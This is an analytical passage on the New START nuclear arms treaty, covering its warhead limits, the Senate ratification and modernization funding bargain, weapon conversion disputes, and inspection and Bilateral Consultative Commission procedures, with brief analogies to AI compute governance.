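The best argument for freedom to mix is that the two forces differed, with most American missile warheads on submarines and most Russian ones on land. Almost any sublimit would therefore have constrained mainly one side, which would have wanted something in return. With eight months to finish, the negotiators would hardly have had time for several such bargains. A treaty without sublimits also needs fewer inspections, because nobody has to prove which category a missile belongs to. And the United States wanted to be free to arrange its own forces.

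The drawback of this freedom is that New START has no rule against the missiles that the Reagan and first Bush administrations feared most. A side could legally put all 1,550 warheads on 155 heavy ICBMs with ten each, one missile more than START I allowed. Russia was not going to do this, since it had only 104 ageing SS-18s left in 2009. But during New START it replaced old single-warhead missiles with new ones that carry several. The United States instead planned to put one warhead on each of its ICBMs, although no treaty in force required this.

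How much this matters in a crisis depends on whose missiles are targeted. To attack 400 American silos with two warheads each, Russia would need 800 warheads, more than half its ceiling, and would destroy only 400 American warheads. The lower ceiling helps make that a bad trade. Russia's SS-18s were a much better target, because in 2009, 208 American warheads could have destroyed 1,040 Russian ones. New START therefore left in place the risk that Biden had raised about SORT, that Russia would keep such missiles on high alert and launch one by accident.

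The Obama administration argued that the treaty still favoured stability because of its discount for bombers. The discount encourages each side to rely on bombers, much as START I's sublimit of 4,900 did. But it doesn't distinguish a warhead on a submarine from one on a vulnerable heavy ICBM.

Giving up the sublimits was probably right in 2010. START I's sublimits would have restricted almost nothing under the new ceiling of 1,550 warheads, since the one for heavy ICBMs alone allowed 1,540. A useful sublimit would have had to be much lower. Russia had resisted START II's ban on land-based MIRVs for seven years, and there is little reason to think it would have accepted a strict limit on them within a year.

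### One deadline instead of three

START I had deadlines at three, five and seven years. SORT had only one, which oddly fell on the treaty's last day. New START also had one deadline, 5 February 2018, but it came seven years into a ten-year treaty, so the ceiling would apply for at least three years.

Kristensen (2009), in *START Follow-On*, objected after the July summit that seven years was very long for a treaty that forced neither side to change much. START I had allowed the same time for far larger cuts. The small size of the cuts may explain why the negotiators set no intermediate ceilings, because a country that gives up a few hundred warheads early takes little risk if its rival delays.

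The single deadline let both militaries put off decisions. In 2010 the Pentagon's plan allowed up to 720 deployed delivery vehicles, 20 over the limit. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators he saw no need to settle the final force yet, and the Pentagon didn't announce it until April 2014. Russia deployed new missiles before it retired the old ones, and for a time it exceeded the ceiling of 1,550 warheads. Some Americans took this as a sign that Russia might not comply. The increase broke no rule because the ceiling did not yet apply, but an intermediate ceiling could have limited it and given both governments an earlier test of Russia's intentions.

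The treaty also allowed one extension of up to five years. Gottemoeller, who devised this provision with her lawyer, argued in 2021 against repeated extensions because they would let governments put off harder goals, such as limiting all warheads, including stored ones. The ceiling would not fall further during the original term or an extension.

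## What Senate approval of New START cost

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, as Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* noted when the treaty reached the full Senate. That is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. In December 2010 Democrats and two allied independents held 58 seats, so President Obama needed nine Republicans. After the November elections, they would hold only 53 seats from January, so he would need 14 Republicans if the vote slipped into 2011.

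The treaty needed Republican votes, which gave leverage to Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who led his party's bargaining. He most wanted money for nuclear modernization. According to the Ploughshares Fund's *$180 Billion for Nuclear Complex Upgrades in Advance of New START*, Republicans insisted they would not support the treaty unless the government modernized the weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that design, make and maintain warheads. They wanted the complex to be able to build more weapons if the country needed them.

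### The section 1251 report

Congress had prepared for this bargain before the treaty existed. Section 1251 of the defence authorization act for 2010, which became law in October 2009, required the president to report on his plans and budgets for nuclear weapons. Obama sent the classified report to Congress with the treaty on 13 May 2010. A government fact sheet from that day gives the main figures for the next ten years as $80 billion for the weapons complex and "well over $100 billion" for delivery vehicles.

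About $9 billion of the May plan's $80 billion was new money. The complex received $6.4 billion in 2010, and raising that budget only to match an assumed 2 percent inflation would have cost about $71 billion over ten years.

Kyl did not think the administration's existing funding plan was enough, and on 16 November he said the Senate should not take up the treaty that year. The next day the administration published a larger plan. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) put the plan's funding for the nuclear weapons complex at more than $85 billion.

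| Budget for the weapons complex | May 2010 plan | November 2010 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $7.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2016 | $8.4 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 2020 | $8.8 billion | $9.4 to $9.8 billion |
| Total, 2011 to 2020 | $80.0 billion | $85.4 to $86.2 billion |

The increase for the five years from 2012 to 2016 was $4.1 billion, not all of which was a concession to Kyl. The detailed version of the plan, *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), attributes part of it to work that had become larger or better defined since May. The Pentagon wanted more refurbished W76 warheads, which submarines carry, than the earlier budget had assumed. About $1.1 billion of the five-year spending was for contractors' pensions, after markets and interest rates had fallen.

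Another $340 million was for two buildings that mattered a great deal to Republicans. The Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee would make uranium parts for warheads, and the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement at Los Alamos, New Mexico, would support work on plutonium. Engineers had completed only 45 percent of the designs. The government estimated that the first would cost $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion and the second $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion. The high estimates together exceeded the low ones by $4.4 billion, which was more than the five-year increase.

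The plan for delivery vehicles was vaguer. It set aside about $32 billion: $29.4 billion up to 2020 for a new class of missile submarine, $1.7 billion up to 2015 for a new bomber, and about $800 million over several years for a new air-launched cruise missile. It had no figure for a new ICBM, because the Pentagon had not decided what kind of missile to build or how to base it. Much of the rest of the $100 billion was for running and maintaining the existing forces, and most of the cost of replacing them would come after 2020.

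*Cost and Goals at Center of Arms Treaty Debate* (Broad, 2010) described the argument as one about purpose as well as money, since the new factories could produce more weapons than ever. The administration's supporters thought Kyl had already won. The directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote on 1 December that the November plan gave "adequate support" for the arsenal under New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex*. Linton Brooks, a former START I negotiator who ran the weapons complex under President George W. Bush, said of Obama's plans, "I'd have killed for that budget", as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

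### The votes

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty on 16 September by 14 votes to 4. All 11 Democrats on the committee and three Republicans, Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, voted for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for New START* (2010). Five other Republicans set out their objections in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*.

The full Senate began its debate on 16 December. Opponents proposed amendments to strike the treaty's language on missile defence and to add language on shorter-range nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that any change to the text would need Russia's agreement and could reopen the whole negotiation, and the Senate rejected the amendments. But it accepted two changes to its own resolution of ratification, one on modernization and one on missile defence. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Obama also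 wrote to senators that the treaty put no limits on American missile defences.

On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Approval required two-thirds of the senators present, which came to 65 because three Republicans were absent, so the treaty passed with six votes to spare. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, but Kyl voted against it.

The White House still gained something by bargaining, because its offer was public and other Republicans could accept it even if Kyl did not. In the Congressional Record (2010), Isakson, who voted yes, called missile defence and modernization "the two contentious points" and thanked the committee's leaders for settling both in the resolution.

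Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, whose state has a missile base, voted against the treaty partly because the administration would not promise to keep all 450 ICBM silos. The Pentagon's 2014 plan kept them all anyway.

### The conditions

The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), has 14 conditions that bind the president, three "understandings" to include in the ratification document that the United States would give Russia, and 12 declarations of the Senate's views.

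Three of the conditions deal with modernization. Before the treaty could take effect, the president had to certify that he intended to modernize or replace all three kinds of delivery vehicle. He also had to certify that he intended to speed up the design of the two new buildings and to request full funding for them once the designs were complete. If Congress later provided less money than the ten-year plan called for, he had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

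These conditions did not guarantee the money, because a president can only promise to request it, and Congress provides it one year at a time. Opponents of the treaty had to accept the new ceiling at once in return for funding spread over ten years. Ukraine and Russia had avoided a similar problem in 1994 by exchanging warheads for reactor fuel in parallel steps, whereas the Senate had only the 60-day report to rely on.

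The Senate required the president to tell Russia, when the two governments exchanged ratification documents, that the United States would keep improving its missile defences in quality and number, and that this would not justify a Russian withdrawal. The Senate also stated its understanding that neither the treaty's preamble nor Russia's statement at the signing put any legal obligation on the United States.

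Another condition required the president to certify that he would seek talks with Russia on shorter-range weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and that the talks would not cover missile defence, though Russia was free to refuse to negotiate. Enzi put Russia's advantage in these weapons at ten to one. New Paradigms Forum's *Selling “New START”* cites former defence secretary James Schlesinger, who told the committee that Russia's shorter-range weapons matter more as both sides' long-range arsenals shrink.

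One declaration has received less attention but matters more for a ratchet. It states that any further agreement obliging the United States to reduce its armaments in a "militarily significant manner" must be a treaty. The next reduction would therefore need two-thirds of the Senate again, and the senators with the deciding votes could again ask for something in return.

Russia's parliament attached its own terms. President Medvedev had hoped that the two legislatures would vote at about the same time, to avoid a repeat of START II. In November 2010 the chairman of the Duma's foreign affairs committee said that the committee would reconsider its support because of the Senate's delay and the American conditions. The Duma moved quickly after the Senate vote, approving the treaty on 25 January 2011 by 350 votes to 96. According to the Congressional Research Service, many provisions of the ratification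 law call on Russia's leaders to fund the modernization of its strategic forces, much as the Senate had done for American ones. The law also treats the preamble as an integral part of the treaty and repeats Russia's warning about missile defence. It requires the two sides to agree how to count any new kind of strategic weapon before either deploys it, whereas the United States held that it could deploy such a weapon before reaching agreement. Neither side's terms changed the text of the treaty, so they didn't need the other's consent.

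### What became of the promise

The ten-year plan began to slip within a year. In August 2011, after a fight over the national debt, Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which capped annual spending, including defence, for ten years. In February 2012 the administration put off the plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years, and in 2014 it cancelled the project. It still planned to build the uranium plant in Tennessee, but as several smaller buildings instead of a single large one.

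Reif (2013) reported in *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* that by 2013 both the administration's requests and the sums Congress provided had fallen below the plan. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee accused Obama of breaking his word and tried to block the money for carrying out New START. Reif points out that the November 2010 plan had called its figures projections, not "fixed in stone". That is a fair legal defence of the administration. But senators who had voted for the treaty because of those figures could reasonably feel cheated, though Congress itself had passed the act that made the figures harder to meet.

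Spending then rose far beyond the 2010 plan. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, projected that American nuclear forces would cost $348 billion from 2015 to 2024. The table adds later CBO estimates from *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* and the latest report, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

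| Ten-year period | CBO estimate | Increase over previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | $348 billion | |
| 2017–2026 | $400 billion | $52 billion |
| 2019–2028 | $494 billion | $94 billion |
| 2021–2030 | $634 billion | $140 billion |
| 2023–2032 | $756 billion | $122 billion |
| 2025–2034 | $946 billion | $190 billion |

These figures include inflation, and each period includes two more years of heavy construction than the one before, so the table exaggerates the growth. The total of $946 billion also covers items outside the 2010 plan, such as warning satellites and $129 billion for likely cost overruns. Even so, nuclear forces are taking a growing share of defence funding, from 3.9 percent in 2014 to the 8.4 percent CBO expects over the decade to 2034. The total may still be too low, because it leaves out a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new ICBM, which had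 not been priced in 2010. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that Sentinel was 81 percent over its original estimate.

### A price, or a bill that was due anyway?

On one reading, Obama agreed to spend this money on new weapons and factories in exchange for Republican votes for a lower ceiling, and the spending made further cuts harder because a country is reluctant to give up weapons it has just paid for. On another reading, the old weapons were wearing out and the United States would have replaced them even without New START, so the treaty affected only the timing.

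The budget record supports the first reading. Between 2005 and 2010, with no arms treaty before the Senate, the weapons complex lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power. In 2010, when Obama needed Republican votes for New START, he asked for an increase of nearly 10 percent in the complex's budget, then added to the plan in November, during the standoff.

But the same figures suggest that an increase was overdue. Restoring the complex's 2005 purchasing power would have taken about $8 billion in 2010, or $9.8 billion in 2020 assuming 2 percent inflation. The November plan reached $9.4 billion to $9.8 billion in 2020, so ten years of increases would have returned the complex to roughly its 2005 purchasing power.

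The evidence for the second reading is strongest for submarines. The Navy had already extended the life of its missile submarines by ten years, and the first of them was due to retire in 2027. Work on their successor began in the 2010 budget year, before Obama signed New START. The Arms Control Association's *New START and Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* describes upgrades to delivery systems, warheads and factories as already under way. Most of the growth in CBO's estimates came years after the vote, when no president was trying to get an arms treaty through the Senate.

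The ICBM is harder to classify. In November 2010 the Pentagon said it did not need to decide on a replacement for several years and could keep the Minuteman III until 2030. A month later the Senate made the president certify that he intended to modernize or replace every part of the force, including ICBMs. He could have met that condition by refurbishing the Minuteman, so the treaty did not oblige anyone to build Sentinel, but it did make giving up ICBMs more awkward for Obama to consider.

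The second reading therefore explains most of the money. The November increase, about $5 billion to $6 billion over ten years, is the part most clearly tied to the vote, though some of it was for pensions and work the complex needed anyway. This was a modest sum for a treaty that passed with six votes to spare. The pledge to keep all three kinds of delivery vehicle was probably the larger concession, because it made it harder for the administration to save money by giving one up.

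## When a weapon stopped counting: conversion and elimination, 1991 to 2018

Each side had to remove weapons from the count to meet a ceiling, so the negotiators had to define when a weapon stopped counting. START I mostly required the owner to destroy the launcher, which was slow and expensive. New START allowed cheaper methods, some of which were easier to reverse. By 2018 Russia was complaining that the United States had removed nearly a hundred launchers and bombers from the count by only disabling them.

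### Destruction under START I

Under START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner of an ICBM silo eliminated it by first moving the missile and its support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. The owner then had to remove the silo door and either dig out the silo to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. This had to be finished within 180 days, and the hole had to stay visible to satellites for another 90 before the owner filled it with earth. The silo stopped counting only when the digging or the explosion was complete.

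For a submarine, the owner could remove the whole missile section, or cut out the launch tubes together with the hull around them. The second method also required the owner to cut each tube in two and leave the pieces in the open beside the submarine. The submarine could return to sea with a new section only if none of its vertical tubes could hold even the owner's smallest SLBM.

To eliminate a bomber, a country had to cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two where the wings joined it. The cuts through the tail and fuselage had to be "at a location obviously not an assembly joint", presumably because mechanics could put an aircraft back together at its joints. The country could instead convert a nuclear bomber to conventional weapons by altering its weapons bays and external weapon attachment points. It then had to park the bomber for up to 20 days so that the other side could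 inspect it.

Satellites could monitor the elimination of silos and submarines, but mobile launchers can be driven away, so inspectors watched their elimination in person. Workers cut the missile-raising frame in two and cut its mountings off the truck. They also removed at least 78 centimetres from the back of the chassis, which left it too short for an ICBM. The owner could then use the truck for other work.

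START I also limited spare mobile missiles to 250 on each side and set rules for destroying the surplus. Workers burned or blew up any solid fuel still inside, then crushed, cut up or exploded the casings. According to the American government's commentary on New START, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, START I had no such procedures for silo-based or submarine missiles. A country could therefore blow up a silo and keep its missile.

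### Why the warheads stayed in storage

None of these procedures destroyed a warhead. Before inspectors arrived to watch a mobile missile being destroyed, the owner had to remove its reentry vehicles. The inspectors confirmed the missile's type and saw it destroyed, but never learned what happened to its warheads.

The negotiators concentrated on launchers for practical reasons. Satellites can confirm that a silo or a submarine's missile section is gone, but to prove it had dismantled a warhead, a country would have to let foreigners near a secret design. Destroying launchers also limits how many stored warheads a country can use, though it can still load them onto any remaining launchers that have room.

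### Cheaper methods under New START

When Obama and Medvedev set the terms for New START in July 2009, they asked for procedures that were simpler and less costly than START I's. Pavel Podvig, an analyst who runs an independent website on Russia's nuclear forces, reports that Russia had complained about the cost of the old ones. The new treaty relaxed the rules for every kind of launcher:

- The owner could fill a silo with rubble, earth or gravel instead of blowing it up or digging it out.
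- A single cut through a bomber's wing, tail or fuselage was enough.
- A mobile launcher lost its launching equipment, but the owner no longer had to cut up the frame or shorten the truck. If the truck stayed at a site declared under the treaty, it needed a different paint scheme.
- A submarine could keep its launch tubes if the owner removed their hatches, the surrounding fairings and any gas generators, the devices that push a missile out of its tube.

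The treaty also let the owner disable some of a submarine's tubes and keep the others in service. Listed methods included making a tube too short or too narrow for a missile and removing critical parts.

Either government could also develop its own method for silos, bombers and the conversion of submarine tubes. It had to describe the method to the other side and, if asked, demonstrate it through the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the joint body that discussed such questions. It also had to exhibit the first converted weapon of each type. According to the American commentary, however, it did not have to wait until the other side's questions were resolved before using a new method.

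By August 2014 contractors in Montana had filled 50 empty Minuteman III silos with earth and gravel and buried their 110-ton doors. Bradley (2014), in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 32*, put the cost at $6 million, or $120,000 per silo. The Air Force planned to eliminate another 50 silos in Wyoming, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Silo-Elimination Process Under Way*.

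New START also took 96 launch tubes off the American count without any more cutting. The tubes were on four submarines that the Navy had finished converting by 2008 to carry up to 154 conventional cruise missiles each. Miasnikov (2023), in *Strategic conventional arms deadlocks and solutions*, explains that START I kept counting the tubes because the conversion had not followed that treaty's procedures. Under New START, the United States only had to show Russia that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Russian inspectors could check again up to six times during the treaty, but no more than twice on any one submarine.

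The greatest benefit to the United States was probably in its remaining missile submarines. It had 14, with 24 tubes each, and wanted to bring the total down from 336 tubes to 280. Under START I it could not have removed four tubes from each submarine without cutting out the rest. It would have had to take three whole submarines out of service:

336 − 3 × 24 = 264 tubes on 11 submarines.

Under New START, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, leaving 280 working tubes. To destroy the force, an enemy would have to find three more submarines than if the United States had cut at least as many tubes by retiring whole submarines.

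These savings made some of the cuts less permanent. A silo full of gravel would be hard to restore secretly, since crews would have to dig it out and fit a new door in view of satellites. A disabled submarine tube is still in a working submarine, next to tubes that carry missiles, and crews could do much of the work of restoring it out of sight. Designers of a compute cap would face a similar choice between destroying surplus AI chips and disabling them.

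### The Trident and B-52H dispute

The United States disabled 56 Trident tubes, four on each of the 14 submarines. As Podvig understands it (*New START controversies*, 2018), crews removed the gas generators and bolted the covers shut.

The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. The Air Force announced the first conversion in September 2015, as part of a programme covering 30 operational aircraft. The other 11 were presumably in storage. The Air Force has not publicly described the changes, but Podvig guesses that they involved the socket connecting a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft. He adds that no bomber conversion is truly irreversible.

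Russia raised its concerns before the deadline, and the United States held a demonstration. According to Podvig, in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued it.

The ceilings took effect on 5 February 2018. The United States had 1,350 deployed warheads, 652 deployed delivery vehicles and a combined total of exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia announced that day that it had also met the limits, but objected that the United States had reached its total partly through conversions that Russia could not confirm. Podvig's *New START reductions completed* (2018) called the objection a "poison pill" in an otherwise positive announcement.

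Russia also objected that the United States had stopped counting four silos used for training. The United States said they were replicas that could not launch a missile. Podvig mostly sided with the Americans, but noted that the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START I. He thought a visit could settle the matter, since the Air Force had once offered public tours of one of them.

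If all the disputed items counted, the American total would be

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901,

which is 101 over the limit. The Caspian Institute's *What is behind the new US proposals of control* gives the same excess.

The disagreement over the Tridents and B-52s concerned two requirements in the treaty's protocol. A conversion had to make the launcher or bomber "incapable of employing" its nuclear weapons, by a method whose results the other side could confirm. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes remained disabled.

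Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point. He argued that if a tube could still take a missile after some work, it was better described as a non-deployed launcher, which would count toward the limit of 800. He suggested that the United States pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. After a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of methods, he said Russia's case might be weaker than he had thought, because the list allowed removing the gas generators instead of making the tube smaller.

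The United States seems to have had the better reading of the treaty's text. The negotiators had deliberately dropped START I's demand for destruction and gave neither side a veto over the other's methods. But Russia was right that the conversions were less secure than the cuts START I required. The right to "confirm" a conversion is also of little use if nothing happens when the side checking it has doubts. The protocol provided for a demonstration but didn't say what should happen if the other side remained unconvinced, and the BCC could not impose a settlement.

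Russian officials took a harder tone during 2018. Vladimir Ermakov, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that the two sides could discuss extending New START only when the United States returned to "the spirit and the letter of the treaty". In February 2019 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the converted weapons could carry 1,286 nuclear warheads in the worst case, according to MPR News' *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble* (2019). He accused the United States of stonewalling Russia's requests for a way to verify that the weapons could not be returned to nuclear use.

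Ryabkov's figure is close to the most these weapons could hold, with eight warheads on each Trident and 20 cruise missiles on each B-52:

56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268.

Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from the bombers, which New START would have counted at one warhead each. Under the treaty's rules, the same weapons would have added 56 × 8 + 41 = 489 warheads. Ryabkov chose the largest number available. The possibility he described was real, but it would have taken a good deal of work, and the United States would have needed 56 spare Tridents to put in the tubes.

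Acton and Vaddi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed that future conversions of launch tubes under the next treaty follow the method the United States had used on its four cruise-missile submarines, a method Moscow had already accepted. To keep the 56 disputed tubes off the count, the United States would have to convert them again in the same way. Acton and Vaddi considered the B-52H problem less serious, but expected it to recur because both countries planned new bombers and might equip only some of them for nuclear weapons.

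The cruise-missile submarines were a good precedent, although an easier case. They no longer carried any ballistic missiles, so inspectors did not have to tell disabled tubes from working ones on the same vessel.

Russia agreed to extend New START in 2021 even though the dispute had not been settled. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) lists poor implementation of parts of the treaty among the reasons Russia suspended it in 2023. The American reply had depended on inspections that would last only as long as the treaty. Since the treaty expired, Russia has had no right to check the tubes, and New START no longer forbids the United States to put missiles back in them.

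### Putting warheads back on a missile

The dispute was about launchers, but the United States could add warheads more easily, and in greater numbers, by filling the missiles it had already deployed. The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States met New START's limits largely by deploying missiles with far fewer warheads than they could carry.

On 1 March 2021 the United States had 206 Trident IIs deployed with 912 warheads, an average of about 4.4 each. If crews filled every missile to the eight that START I had assigned it, they would add

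206 × 8 − 912 = 736 warheads.

The United States had 1,357 accountable warheads that day, so returning all 736 would have raised the total to 2,093, which is 543 above the ceiling. Only 193 of them could have gone back on legally. The United States would not have needed to build any missiles or submarines. If it had also restored the 56 disabled tubes and found missiles for them, it could have added another 448 warheads.

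In practice the increase might be smaller or slower. Crews would have to bring submarines into port and take the warheads out of storage, and a full load shortens a missile's range. But an increase this large would have been impossible if the United States had met the ceiling by scrapping Tridents and their tubes.

START I made a country accept much tighter restrictions before it could lower a missile's warhead count. In the treaty text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the limits on downloading missiles other than the Minuteman III include the following:

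- The owner could take no more than four warheads off each missile.
- It could take no more than 500 off all of these missiles together.
- Submarines based on the same ocean could not carry missiles of one type with different warhead counts.

Taking four warheads off each of 206 Tridents would remove 824, so the United States could not have counted all of them as reductions under START I.

New START had none of these restrictions, and the total fell as soon as crews took warheads off missiles. A country could therefore meet the ceiling quickly and cheaply while keeping the missiles it would need to exceed the ceiling again.

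That capacity also affected what the end of the treaty might cost. In August 2020, the Congressional Budget Office found that the cost of exceeding New START's limits could range from modest to extremely large, according to the Arms Control Association. The cheapest option was presumably to put stored warheads back on existing missiles, since building new missiles would cost far more.

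## Inspections and the Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2011 to 2020

New START's warhead ceiling applied to the number of warheads actually on each missile, which satellite images don't show. Each side therefore had to declare its figures and let the other side's inspectors check a sample. Both governments also wanted to spend less on checking than they had under START I. In the preamble to the *New START Treaty*, they called for a system "adapted, simplified, and made less costly".

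### Data, notifications and telemetry

The two sides exchanged their first full set of data on 22 March 2011, 45 days after the treaty took effect, and updated it every six months. The database listed the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons the treaty covered, along with a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, for every missile and bomber. Between updates, each side notified the other when it moved a weapon from one declared site to another.

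These rules created a record of each missile's movements. A new Russian ICBM became subject to the treaty when it left the factory, and if it used solid fuel, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before it left. The missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between sites. When it reached a base, Russia added its identifier to the list for that base. If an American inspector later found an unlisted missile there, it would be evidence of either a clerical error or an undeclared weapon.

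By 1 April 2020 the two sides had exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about six a day since the treaty took effect.

The totals could be informative too. Between March and September 2020, the number of deployed American delivery vehicles rose by 20 and the number of deployed warheads by 84, probably because a submarine with 20 missile tubes had returned from maintenance. If nothing else changed, its missiles carried about 4.2 warheads each. Outsiders could learn less about Russia, which published only its totals. Both governments kept site coordinates and unique identifiers secret.

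Both sides still did much of their monitoring by satellite. New START kept START I's ban on hiding weapons from satellites, although each side could still use shelters and its usual covers at ICBM bases. The United States probably lost little by giving up its monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant. One American inspector had called the work there "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

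Telemetry also mattered less than under START I. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its recordings and playback equipment to the other. A second agreement, signed the same day, required the data to cover a test flight from the ignition of the first stage to the command that separated the last stage from the device that dispenses the warheads. The data could therefore leave out the warhead releases that START I's counting rules had depended on.

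### One inspection, from notice to count

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked non-deployed weapons and confirmed conversions and eliminations. They could also visit sites that had supposedly stopped handling missiles. Under START I, checking a base's data and counting the warheads on a missile had been separate inspections, but a Type One inspection combined them. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers the 18 equivalent to 28 under START I:

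10 × 2 + 8 = 28.

Russia could send inspectors to an American base, such as the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, on as little as 32 hours' notice, which left the Americans little time to take surplus warheads off their missiles.

The team landed at an agreed point of entry, where American escorts examined its equipment. The equipment could include neutron detectors, which help tell a nuclear object from a non-nuclear one. Under a 2017 agreement, the team had to take home any detector that could also measure other kinds of radiation, presumably because such measurements might reveal something about a warhead's design. Each side could put its own seals on the carrying cases, so neither could tamper with the detectors unnoticed.

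At the base, the Americans told the Russian inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. Until then the Russians had known only the total for the base. The inspectors then chose one missile to check, so the Americans had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one would be checked.

The Americans could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them with the cover on. Small groups of inspectors viewed the front of the missile and compared their count with the number from the briefing.

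In 2014, the Bilateral Consultative Commission added one more step for the Trident II. While the last group of inspectors watched, the Americans twice measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. This showed that they had fitted the cover as they had at a demonstration in 2005. Presumably, a cover in a different position might have concealed something.

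New START allowed a Russian inspector to confirm that a Trident carried four warheads, whereas START I had allowed the inspector to confirm only that it carried no more than eight.

Checking one missile per visit may seem too little, but the chance of catching a cheat grows with each visit. Suppose that a country has 300 missiles and hides an extra warhead on 30 of them. The other side makes eight visits a year to missile bases and picks a missile at random each time. The chance that it finds at least one of the 30 is

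1 − 0.9⁸ = 57 percent in one year, and

1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92 percent in three.

That is a large risk to take for 30 warheads. The inspectors' real odds were somewhat worse, because they could not choose a missile on a submarine at sea.

Inspections began in April 2011. Each side used all 18 in each of the treaty's first nine years, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Each carried out two more in early 2020 before the pandemic stopped them, which makes

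2 × (9 × 18 + 2) = 328 inspections.

New START had 36 inspections a year, fewer than half as many as START I had during its reductions. By early 2018 the two sides had also held at least 15 exhibitions, at which one side showed the other a new or converted weapon. NTI's *The End of New START* describes how an American attempt to restart inspections in 2022 failed.

### What the BCC could decide

Article XII of the *New START Treaty* set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) and left its powers and procedures to Part Six of the Protocol, the detailed rules attached to the treaty. The BCC consisted of an American and a Russian delegation, each with a commissioner who signed the commission's agreements. Since there were only two parties, each could block any decision.

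The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, describes how the commission was to work. The BCC had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. It could resolve questions about compliance, agree on further measures to improve how the treaty worked, and decide how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon. It was to discuss telemetry once a year, and either side could raise any other issue.

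The Bilateral Consultative Commission's (BCC) discussions were confidential unless both sides agreed to release the details, but its written agreements were public unless the BCC decided otherwise. Keeping the discussions confidential probably made it easier for a delegation to admit a mistake or drop a complaint, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the BCC handled disputes.

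Article XV set the main limit on the BCC's power. The two delegations could change the Protocol without going back to their legislatures, as long as the change did "not affect substantive rights or obligations" under the treaty. They could, for example, replace one approved detector with another. They could also have used the BCC to negotiate a lower ceiling, such as 1,500 warheads instead of 1,550, but that would have been an amendment, which both countries would have had to ratify.

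The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation defended this limit on the BCC's authority as protecting the Senate's constitutional role. Without it, a president could have persuaded the Senate to accept one ceiling and then agreed to a much lower one with Moscow. The rule also prevented the two governments from quietly raising the ceiling. Some AI proposals would let a standing body change compute thresholds, but the BCC could not raise or lower the treaty's ceilings.

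It wasn't always obvious which changes were substantive. The Protocol defined a mobile launcher as the equipment that raises and fires a missile together with the "self-propelled device on which it is mounted". A railcar has no engine of its own, so critics asked in 2010 whether Russia could put ICBMs on trains without counting them. The Congressional Research Service thought it couldn't, because the treaty limited all ICBM launchers, and its definition of a launcher was broad enough to include one on a railcar. On that reading, the BCC could simply have corrected the definition of a mobile launcher if Russia had brought back rail-based missiles, which it had retired by 2007.

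That solution assumed Russia would agree that the trains already counted. If Russia had disagreed, the new definition would have added to its obligations, and it could have refused the change or insisted on a formal amendment. The same problem arose with any new kind of weapon, because either side could ask the BCC to consider one, but the other did not have to accept that the treaty covered it.

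### What it did decide

The BCC published eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017. The last three used its power to change the Protocol.

| No. | Date | Subject | Changed the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February 2012 | Demonstrating telemetry recordings and playback equipment | No |
| 2 | 7 February 2012 | The part of a test flight that telemetry must cover | No |
| 3 | 21 September 2012 | Buying each other's playback equipment | No |
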